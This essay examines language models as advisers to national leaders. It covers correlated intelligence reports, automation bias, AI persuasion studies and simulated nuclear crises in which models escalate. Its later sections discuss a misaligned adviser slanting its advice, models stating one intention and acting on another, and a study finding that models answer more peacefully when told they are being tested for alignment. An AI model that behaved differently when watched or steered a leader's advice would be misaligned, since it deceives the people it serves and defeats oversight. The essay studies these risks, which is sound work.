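Leaders seldom rely on a single report, and agreement between several is usually a good reason to believe them. Suppose a leader thinks a threat is 10% likely, or odds of 1 to 9, and then reads five independent reports that it is real. If each report is three times as likely to appear when the threat is real as when it isn't, each one triples his odds. After five reports the odds are 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, so he should believe the threat is about 96% likely.

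If one model wrote all five reports from the same material, the last four add no evidence. The odds rise only once, to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. A leader whose threshold for war is 50%, and who didn't know the reports shared a source, would go to war on evidence that supports only 25%.

Real cases fall between fully independent reports and reports that repeat each other, because the same model may read different documents for different agencies. Two independent reports would justify 50% confidence, three 75% and four 90%. The leader needs to know how many separate sources there are and can't work that out from the number of reports.

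In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to judge whether five missile alerts were real. The computer at his early-warning centre had reported one American launch and then four more, all detected by the same satellite system, and ground radar had confirmed none of them. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, though he later said he had been far from sure. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov knew the system was new and had reasons to doubt it. A president who reads five well-written assessments on five different letterheads has no similar reason for doubt, even if all five share a source.

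An adviser can also repeat the leader's own opinion. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (November 2026), Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their enemies, writes that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". An adviser that agrees with the leader whatever the facts is as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right, so its agreement should not change his estimate. But a leader who starts at 30% and mistakes that agreement for an independent report of the kind above will go to 56%. If he asks again the next morning and makes the same mistake, he will go to 79%.

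A courtier who habitually agrees with a leader is known to want something, and his colleagues can see him agreeing. But many people regard a computer as neutral, so they treat its agreement as evidence that the leader is right.

### Curveball

One source's lies have already reached the top of a government this way, without AI. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and falsely told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American intelligence knew him as Curveball.

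The Germans would not let American interrogators question Curveball, and passed on accounts of their own interviews instead. American defence intelligence circulated almost a hundred reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the *Report to the President* (2005) of the commission that investigated the intelligence failure. The mobile laboratories he had described then appeared in the intelligence agencies' joint estimate on Iraq in October 2002. The commission found that this part of the estimate depended almost entirely on him.

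On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and he cited four human sources. Four sources sounded like strong confirmation, but the main one, Curveball, had invented his account. Another was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had marked as a fabricator the year before, in a notice that failed to stop others from using his story. American forces invaded Iraq the next month and found no such laboratories.

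In 2011 al-Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had seen a chance to help bring down Saddam Hussein's government and had taken it. In cheap-talk terms, he was an adviser with a large bias, and he influenced the decision because the people at the top didn't know about his bias. Some people lower down had doubts. According to the commission, a German official warned the CIA in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but the story still went into Powell's speech.

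The Bush administration had been planning for war with Iraq since late 2001, so Curveball did not cause the war. The administration also had other mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, such as the supposed nuclear purpose of some aluminium tubes. Curveball probably did more to help it justify the war than to make the president want it. Even so, a leader who must persuade a legislature and allies needs reasons to present, and a false source can supply them.

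The Curveball case suggests how a machine's fabrication could spread. Each office that passed on his account made it look more official, and each was further from anyone who had questioned him. The false report about a Chinese ship spread in a similar way in 2026, but it took much less time to get from an analyst's chatbot to aircraft in the air. Investigators could eventually find Curveball in Germany and question him, but if they put the same question to a model again, they might get a different answer.

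### Presidents and their hawks

The best evidence that advice changes the decisions of heads of government comes from the Cold War. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how hawkish, or ready to favour force, each of 1,134 officials was. Hawkish officials gave more hawkish advice. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a conflictual policy, even after the researchers accounted for his own leanings.

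This evidence comes from decisions by real presidents, which no laboratory study can offer, but the advisers were not assigned at random. A president who is already leaning toward force may call in more generals, which would produce much the same pattern even if they didn't change his mind. Adjusting for a president's general disposition doesn't fully remove this problem, since the same president may be more inclined to use force in one crisis than in another.

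The finding is also hard to explain as cheap talk. Presidents knew which of their advisers were hawks, and a president who discounted their advice properly would have been hard to persuade. Perhaps presidents didn't discount it enough, or perhaps the hawks contributed more than opinions. They had arguments and worked-out plans, and a defence secretary who loses an argument can resign and tell Congress why. A chatbot can supply arguments and plans, but a president doesn't have to worry that it will resign, and that alone may make it less influential than a human hawk.

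Presidents also resist advice. On 19 October 1962 the Joint Chiefs urged Kennedy to attack the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade. An essay at Lawfare, which imagines a "Presidential Model" built for the office, points out that the CIA had vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island, and argues that AI would surely have improved the intelligence. That is too confident, since software reading the same photographs could not have counted soldiers hidden from the camera. But a better estimate would have given Kennedy another reason to avoid an invasion, because he would have known how many Soviet soldiers it would have to kill.

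Yarhi-Milo's earlier book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), suggests that leaders may pay little attention to formal estimates of any kind. It compares British leaders' judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the Carter and Reagan administrations' judgments of the Soviet Union, with their intelligence agencies' assessments. The agencies concentrated on the enemy's military capabilities, while leaders gave more weight to their own expectations and to vivid impressions, such as those Reagan formed in his meetings with Gorbachev.

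A slanted written estimate might go unread, as many honest ones do, but a chatbot answers the leader's own question, in his own terms, at any hour. Trump spent hours with Grok, according to TIME, and few intelligence estimates have held a president's attention for that long. It is unclear whether a leader experiences such a conversation more as a document or as a meeting, and the answer matters a great deal for how much it changes his decisions.

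### Trust in a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some could then accept or refuse a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its suggestions. Those with a little knowledge relied on them too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident participants were in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

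Many heads of government are probably near the middle of that curve, having used chatbots for some months without technical training. The experiment doesn't show that a leader would defer to a chatbot about a war. Its participants had to identify aircraft as either friendly or hostile, with nothing at stake and no staff to consult. But it does suggest that as a leader becomes more familiar with these tools, he might become less careful for a while before becoming more careful.

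In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants in a simulation identify people as enemy fighters or civilians from brief, confusing images and decide whether to launch a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their decision. The robot's opinions were random, so participants' accuracy got considerably worse.

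The study's images were deliberately confusing, and people who aren't sure what they saw have good reason to listen to someone else. Someone who had studied a neighbour's army for twenty years would presumably resist the advice for longer. The closest real equivalent to the participants' situation is a president with a few minutes to decide whether a missile warning is genuine. The president would also have an unclear picture and no time to get a better one, and most participants in that position followed a machine's random advice.

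Experts sometimes trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people relied more on numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did. Because the advice was good, their forecasts were worse. An experienced general might resist a sound AI adviser as well as a slanted one because he prefers his own judgment.

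Many commanders seem to work like that. Søren Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers for *What Military Commanders Do and How They Do It* (2022), and concluded that they make the key decisions in planning by professional judgment, discretion and intuition. A commander who decides this way may not compare probabilities with a threshold. To change his decision, an adviser would have to influence which situation he thinks he recognises, such as another Munich or another Vietnam. No experiment described here measures that influence.

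There is still a general reason to take experiments on the public seriously. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer pooled 162 comparisons in which political elites and ordinary people had received the same experimental treatment. He concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups' decisions. The elites in these studies are mostly officials, legislators and other professionals, and rarely, if ever, include a sitting president. Even so, a leader's high position is not enough to show that he or she is immune to an effect found in the public.

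### Machines that persuade

The experiments on automation bias mostly involve a recommendation without an argument, but a language model can also argue for its advice, and recent models argue very well. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed answers on a questionnaire because participants paid with their own money.

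In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The most persuasive models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information quickly, and the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

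The last finding is uncomfortable for leaders because a thorough briefing contains many facts, and a large volume of plausible facts was what moved people in these experiments. In the persuasion model above, the adviser slants its inquiry but never misreports the findings. A real system that had learned to persuade could also misreport them.

Participants in such studies usually discuss a subject they haven't thought about much, with nobody present to argue the other side. A prime minister has defended his position on the neighbouring country for years, often in public. He also has a foreign minister who will tell him if the AI's advice makes no sense. Having someone in the room to argue against the AI probably protects him better than a sceptical temperament does, but he loses that protection if he consults the AI in private.

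Advice that changes a leader's opinion changes his decision only if he was near his threshold for acting. Suppose an adviser can raise any leader's estimate of a threat by ten percentage points, and leaders strike when their estimate reaches 50%. A leader who starts at 20% ends at 30% and does nothing, while one who starts at 45% ends at 55% and strikes. If leaders' starting estimates were spread evenly from zero to 100%, the advice would change the decision in only one crisis in ten, which is still twice the share for the five-point shift in the earlier example.

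Those starting estimates are probably not spread evenly, because a leader is more likely to ask for advice when he can't make up his mind. A president who is already sure whether an attack is coming will ask about something else, or ask his generals for a plan if he expects one.

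## What language models recommend in simulated crises

Undecided leaders are the easiest to sway, so it matters which way an AI adviser would push them. Because reports of real exchanges like Trump's with Grok are rare, researchers have put language models into invented crises and counted their choices. Their results seem to conflict. In every game of one tournament, at least one side threatened to use nuclear weapons. In another study, the models took the most aggressive option once in more than 700 decisions.

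### How the tests work

In a typical test, the researcher describes a crisis, asks a model to act as a country's leader or advise one, and gives it a list of possible actions. Each action has a place on an escalation ladder, an idea the American strategist Herman Kahn set out in the 1960s, with diplomatic protests near the bottom and all-out nuclear war at the top. The researcher runs the simulation several times and reports how far the model escalates.

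Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2024. As Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, each of five models played eight countries at once over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Scores ran from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without the usual training on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most. Because it takes thirty peace offers to offset one nuclear attack, a high average score can come from a single day's actions.

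In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. The newer tests have no human players, so they can show that one model is more warlike than another but not that either is more warlike than a human cabinet.

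In 2025 the CSIS Futures Lab tested seven models on 400 scenarios and collected 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. The scenarios covered escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the answers varied considerably between models. According to Elbaum and Panter, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or the United Kingdom.

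### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

Both sides moved at the same time. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the enemy's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. The side whose action scored higher gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large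 enough lead won the game.

News reports often quote a figure of 95% from this tournament, some for nuclear signaling and some for nuclear use. Payne gives 95%, or 20 of the 21 games, for both. In 20 games both sides at least signaled, which could mean only announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In 20 games at least one side escalated to a limited nuclear strike or beyond. The exception to the second count must be the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, because neither side went beyond signaling.

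The count for nuclear use includes every action that scored 450 or more, and two of those actions are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. Three times a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Payne also built in random accidents, which could turn a nuclear test into a strike that nobody had chosen. Deliberate nuclear strikes may therefore have occurred in slightly fewer than 20 games. The count also doesn't mean that a given model has a 95% chance of using nuclear weapons, because 32 of the 42 sides in the 21 games, about three quarters, reached a score of 450. Claude did so on 12 of the 14 sides it played, Gemini on 11 and GPT-5.2 on 9. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

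### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against the other models and crossed the nuclear line on only one of the six sides it played. With one, it won six of eight games and crossed the line every time. In a dispute over mining rights, it was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won.

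Claude behaved much the same with or without a deadline. It escalated steadily, often as far as threatening the enemy's cities, but never to all-out war. It won all six open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline, largely because GPT-5.2 no longer showed restraint. Gemini was erratic throughout. In a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy first strike, it chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. On the first turn of the same scenario, Claude noted that the intelligence it had was only "moderate with significant gaps" and made no hostile move.

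Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also differed from the open-ended ones in their stories. Two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the player's state or regime with destruction, and none of the open-ended ones did. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a deadline scenario about mining rights, which are hardly a matter of survival. In earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, it had held back even when the scenario said that survival required striking first. So the deadline probably mattered, though four open-ended games against rivals are a small sample.

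This result makes it harder to choose an AI adviser, because real crises often have deadlines. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only on slow-moving crises would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious, but it might have given quite different advice when an ultimatum was about to expire.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, in about 7% of choices. AI advisers that behaved this way would be little help to a leader trying to end a war.

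The rules explain part of this behavior, since a model that never conceded may simply have been responding to what the game rewarded. A concession lost ground and gained nothing in return, because the two sides had no way to sign a settlement. A game ended when one side took a decisive lead or surrendered, when both sides were destroyed, or when the turns ran out. Nuclear combat reduced a side's forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

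The tournament also tested how well the models predicted the enemy's next move, which is much closer to an adviser's job. Claude's forecast was within 50 points of the enemy's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. That was good enough for routine turns, but some of the worst errors came when a game was about to be decided. On the eleventh turn of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and thought GPT-5.2's earlier restraint meant its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. Gemini made a similar mistake after 18 turns of a 20-turn game, expecting an all-out conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 struck with nuclear weapons. An enemy's cautious record is good evidence until its circumstances change, and a leader is most likely to ask for a forecast just after such a change.

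One model might advise both sides in a war, so the three games in which a model played a copy of itself are also relevant. Claude's copies reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2's copies played all 40 turns without a nuclear strike. With only one game per model, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that copies do not automatically make peace with each other.

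### Recommendations to named countries

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations instead of having them play leaders. Benjamin Jensen's team at CSIS worked with Scale AI, the company that leads the Pentagon's Thunderforge project. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. A typical prompt describes a crisis facing a named nuclear power and asks what that country should do. The model can recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

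These questions have no correct answer, so the benchmark measures what a model tends to choose. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of the answers from ERNIE and 23% of those from GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers and nuclear use in 1.9%, the highest rate of any model for each.

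The same model often answered the same question differently. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a leader who asks once has a 20% chance of hearing that advice. A leader who wants to hear it can raise the chance to 49% by asking three times.

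Inconsistency makes a model a bad adviser, but its effect over many crises is partly random. DeepSeek was the least consistent model, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it had also given a non-nuclear answer. Gemini was the most consistent. Jensen and colleagues warn that consistency does not make an answer safer, and Gemini's record on nuclear use supports them.

Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% when they advised Pakistan and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter an Indian conventional attack, and the models sometimes reasoned from a country's real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The low American figure also fits with the earlier CSIS finding that models were most aggressive on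 behalf of the United States and the United Kingdom. A country with very strong conventional forces has less need of nuclear threats, so an adviser could be restrained about nuclear weapons and still quick to recommend air strikes.

Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. This increased the share of nuclear recommendations by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change.

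### Allies and agreements

Models' advice on alliances matters as much as their advice on force, but the tests barely cover it. In one of Payne's scenarios, each leader learned that three allies would reconsider their commitments if he looked weak, and that backing down would cause others to defect. Claude and Gemini escalated that crisis to threats against cities in 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 let it continue for 40. The allies in this scenario never speak, and their only role is to make retreat more damaging. Real allies often urge restraint, as UN members did in 1951 when they worried about a second invasion of North Korea.

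The best evidence on cooperation between rivals comes from the benchmark's 25 arms control scenarios, in which the model must recommend joining an agreement or staying out. GLM advised against cooperation in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE favored it in 59% and GPT-5.2 in 56%. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it advised against agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A model's caution about force is therefore a poor predictor of whether it would recommend a treaty.

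The refusals are partly due to the answer options the models were given. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with an added "none of the above" option, and on arms control the models chose it 14 times out of 24. Each time, they proposed cooperation with conditions, which negotiators would recognise as the normal answer but which was missing from the original list.

### The same crisis in Japanese

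*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests models on a single crisis and changes only the language. The model advises a country called Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a made-up resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so it can destroy Beta and win the game without risking retaliation. The first nine rounds are fixed in advance, and the model decides only the tenth. The prompt states that the model's leadership expects it to win, and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the crisis as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike.

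In one version, Alpha already controls 55% of the resource and Beta controls 10%, so a launch is pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of these runs in English but in none in Japanese, while Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% in English and 13% in Japanese. In another version, the two countries are level, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

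The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it to reason in English, the model launched in 93% of the cases where a launch was pointless. When told to reason in Japanese, with the same prompt, it launched in 37%. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up civilian deaths or moral duty, which the prompt had not mentioned. Hiroshima and Nagasaki have shaped Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which may explain this, but Touchent could not see what the companies had trained their models on.

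The instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, though nothing about Alpha, Beta or the game changed. A staff officer might add such an instruction to a prompt to get a more careful answer, without suspecting that it would affect the recommendation.

These results rest on 30 runs for each combination, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the family that showed the strongest effect, translated the prompts. Even so, they suggest that allies could receive different advice from the same model without realizing it. If officials in Tokyo and Washington asked it the same question, each in their own language, one government might receive more cautious advice than the other.

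### Models that held back

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found much calmer behavior. The models faced a crisis at sea and disputes over a border and a trade route. They could negotiate for a certain half point, match the other side's move for an even chance of one point, or escalate for a one in four chance of two points, so each choice was worth half a point on average. In the three English-language crises, the models escalated once in about 720 decisions.

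The models were less peaceful than that figure suggests. They matched the other side's move in about 43% of those decisions, and in the crisis at sea, matching meant sending forces into contested waters. The border dispute was also run in French, and in that version the models escalated in 12 of 245 decisions. Payne had to leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often declined to make military decisions.

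Models took more risks when the prompt described their side as losing. In the English border dispute, they matched the other side in 75% of decisions when they were losing ground and in 32% when they stood to gain it, though the odds were the same. People also tend to gamble more to avoid a loss than to make a gain, a pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. A leader who feels he is losing will probably say so when he asks for advice, since he can hardly avoid describing his position.

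When their team was behind in a championship game with the same three gambles, the models took the riskiest play 86% of the time, so the odds alone don't explain why they avoided escalating. Payne thinks the language of diplomacy and border crises leads models to act responsibly, and considers earlier warnings about escalation too simple.

Elbaum and Panter accept that models can escalate but argue that users can easily reduce escalation. They repeated Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its answers, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

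But the same model played all eight countries, so the instruction made both the user's side and its enemies less aggressive. A president who added such a sentence to his own prompt would not change his opponent's prompt. A lower temperature also makes a model repeat its likeliest answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good. And if a fifty-word instruction can make a model less aggressive, another of the same length could presumably make it more aggressive.

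### Why the results conflict

GPT-5.2's results varied widely across three of the 2026 tests. It launched a nuclear strike in at least 93% of Touchent's runs for every language and version of the game, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in the benchmark. In Payne's tournament it was timid in one set of games and ruthless in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the models that almost never escalated in Payne's 2025 study, but it threatened cities in most of its games in the 2026 tournament. Much of the difference must come from how the tests were designed.

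The studies probably differ most in how they rewarded escalation. Under Touchent's rules and those of the 2026 tournament, the side that escalated further gained territory. In the 2025 study, escalating brought no more reward on average than negotiating, and in the benchmark there was nothing to win. Models escalated most where escalation was rewarded and where the researcher had asked them to win. ChatGPT's restraint in the George Mason game, where the prompt penalised escalation, fits this pattern.

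Some of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in another. A tournament game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 48% of games would include at least one. With a 5% chance, 81% would. A recommendation that is rare in single answers can therefore become likely over a long crisis, in which a leader may consult an adviser every day.

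The lists of options also affect the results. In the benchmark, a model cannot ask for more information, talk to an ally or send a private message to the enemy. The 2025 study does not count sending warships to match the other side's as escalation, though a frightened enemy might see it that way.

### Playing a leader and advising one

A model's choices in a simulated crisis depend partly on the character it is told to play. Payne described one leader as cautious and image-conscious and the other as unpredictable and given to bravado. Gemini, playing the unpredictable leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". A good actor would also have played that leader rashly. But each model played both leaders and kept much of its own style in each role, so the assigned characters explain only some of what the models did.

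An adviser can argue against acting at all, as Claude did in its memo on Iran for Alex de Waal. The Claude model in the tournament, which was older than or similar to the one that wrote the memo, had no president to advise and had to pick a move every turn.

The adviser's role does not necessarily make a model careful. Touchent's models were advisers, and most recommended a launch that brought no strategic benefit. None of these studies put the same model through the same crisis in both roles, so nobody knows how much the role alone changes a model's behavior.

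None of the tests includes the leader being advised. A real president has views, and a sycophantic model might respond to them with more or less aggressive advice than models gave in response to these neutral prompts.

### Leanings and aims

The argument that an adviser could gain power through its advice requires a misaligned system to steer that advice toward its own aims. These tests show that models have leanings. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain. In the tournament, Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never went on to destroy them all. A government that bought GLM instead of ERNIE would receive a nuclear recommendation nearly three times as often, even if nobody intended this.

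A model's leaning can come from its training data, the people who rated its answers or the wording of the question, and none of these requires the model to have aims. No scenario gave the models anything to gain for themselves, such as staying in use for as long as the war lasted, so the tests could not have revealed a self-interested aim. The models mostly pursued the goal the researcher gave them, which was to win.

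In the tournament, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in nuclear crises it usually went further than it had said. This deceived the enemy on behalf of the state Claude was playing, in a game where players chose their announcements and actions separately. It shows that a model can state one intention and act on another, which a misaligned adviser would need to do, but it isn't evidence that Claude would deceive the leader it was serving.

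A model trying to cause war would also probably push in the same direction in every test, and these models don't. Claude was hawkish in both of Payne's studies, but later versions were among the more restrained models in the benchmark and in Touchent's game. This is only weakly reassuring, because a model hiding such an aim might behave differently once it recognised a test, and a contest over an imaginary mineral is easy to recognise as one.

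GPT-5.2 seemed peaceful throughout one set of games, then used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne suspects that the model's restraint came from training on human ratings, which taught it to avoid escalation but didn't forbid it. An outsider can't confirm this. If training can leave a tendency that appears only under a deadline, it could also leave a more dangerous one that appears only in conditions nobody has thought to test.

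## Whether a misaligned adviser would be noticed

The argument that a misaligned system could gain power through its advice depends on nobody noticing the slant in time. People usually discover that a machine is faulty by using it and seeing what goes wrong. That works badly for advice on war, so a government would have to rely more on tests and on closely reading what the adviser writes.

### Counting forecasts

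Leaders make too few decisions on war to test an adviser the way a hospital can test software that reads X-rays, by comparing thousands of its readings with what doctors found later. The results of decisions on war also come late. The commission that traced the claim about Iraqi mobile laboratories to Curveball reported in 2005, two years after the invasion. In that case soldiers could at least look for the laboratories. When a leader strikes first, nobody can see whether the other side would have attacked. The slanted adviser in the earlier example of 100 crises looked reliable for the same reason.

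Suppose, more simply, that events settle every forecast. When a well-calibrated adviser says 70%, the event happens seven times in ten. A slanted adviser also says 70%, but the event happens only six times in ten. A statistician who accepts a 5% risk of accusing the good adviser, and wants an 80% chance of catching the slanted one, needs this many settled forecasts:

[(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 172

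The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Over 172 forecasts, the good adviser will be right about 120 times and the slanted one about 103 times. Luck typically moves either total by about six, so an alarm triggered by 108 or fewer correct forecasts would usually tell them apart. Ten forecasts are hardly any use, because the good adviser has a 35% chance of getting six or fewer right and the slanted one has a 38% chance of getting seven or more.

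A large bias in an AI adviser's forecasts is easier to detect than a small one. If only 40% of the events it rates 70% likely happen, about 20 such forecasts are enough to reveal the bias. Detecting a bias of five percentage points takes about 675, and a bias that small could still tip an undecided leader.

A leader who faced one decision on war a year would need 172 years to collect the evidence. Presidents consult their advisers much more often. The 2,685 deliberations that Jost, Kertzer and colleagues studied average about 65 a year, and if each had produced one 70% forecast that later proved right or wrong, a president would have had enough evidence in under three years. But few foreign policy meetings produce a numerical forecast that anyone can check, and most are not about going to war.

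An adviser could also make many forecasts in each crisis. At 20 per crisis, nine crises would be enough if the forecasts were independent, but forecasts about the same crisis tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.2, 20 forecasts provide only as much information as about four independent ones, and the statistician needs about 41 crises.

Routine forecasts about ceasefires, elections and troop movements would accumulate much faster. An adviser that made 20 a month at 70% would reach 172 in nine months. Checking these forecasts would be a good way to find an adviser that is generally unreliable, but it would probably miss one that is reliable on small matters and slanted on large ones. If a tenth of the forecasts carried the ten-point slant, the overall rate would fall only from 70% to 69%, and detecting the difference would take more than 16,000 forecasts.

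Officials also can't infer from a poor record alone that a system is misaligned or steered, since ordinary error could produce the same 60%. They would have more reason to suspect it if the system's mistakes all favoured the same outcome, such as a longer war.

### One added sentence

Officials can also test a model on thousands of invented crises before they rely on it, as researchers have done in wargames. The results are useful only if the model would answer a prime minister the same way it answers a tester. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found that a single sentence about testing changed the answers.

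Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, gave 20 models from 13 developers the role of a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model received analysts' forecasts of the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each of the five forecasts was either low or high, which makes 32 possible combinations. The model then rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100.

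Every model judged every combination ten times in each of two conditions, for 12,800 judgments in total. The only difference was that the prompt in one condition began with "You are tested for alignment with human values."

Adding the sentence lowered the average willingness to start the war from 20.72 to 7.29, a fall of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). All 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed least, by 5.41 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's willingness fell from 26.83 to 0.06, so it refused almost any war whatever the forecasts were.

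The sentence also changed which forecasts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, the probability of success had the largest effect on eight models, and the forecast of civilian victims had the largest effect on the other 12. Because scores bunched near zero with the sentence, Chupilkin measured each effect against the spread of the model's own scores in that condition. The table gives the change in willingness, in standard deviations, when a forecast went from low to high.

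| Forecast | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Civilian victims became the top consideration for many models mainly because the models gave less weight to the prospect of victory. The weight on civilian victims itself rose only slightly, and chance could explain the rise. Dead soldiers and economic damage also received less weight. Chupilkin calls this a "selective suppression of considerations that justify war". An examiner who looked only at the average would have seen 20 models becoming more peaceful and missed the change in their reasons.

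He concludes from the experiment only that a model's answers depend on what it has been told about the test. The experiment does not establish deception or "faking" in any model, and comparing answers cannot reveal a model's intentions. A model might innocently and reasonably read the sentence as a request to give human values more weight, and a human official who knew that an ethics committee would read his memo might also write a gentler one.

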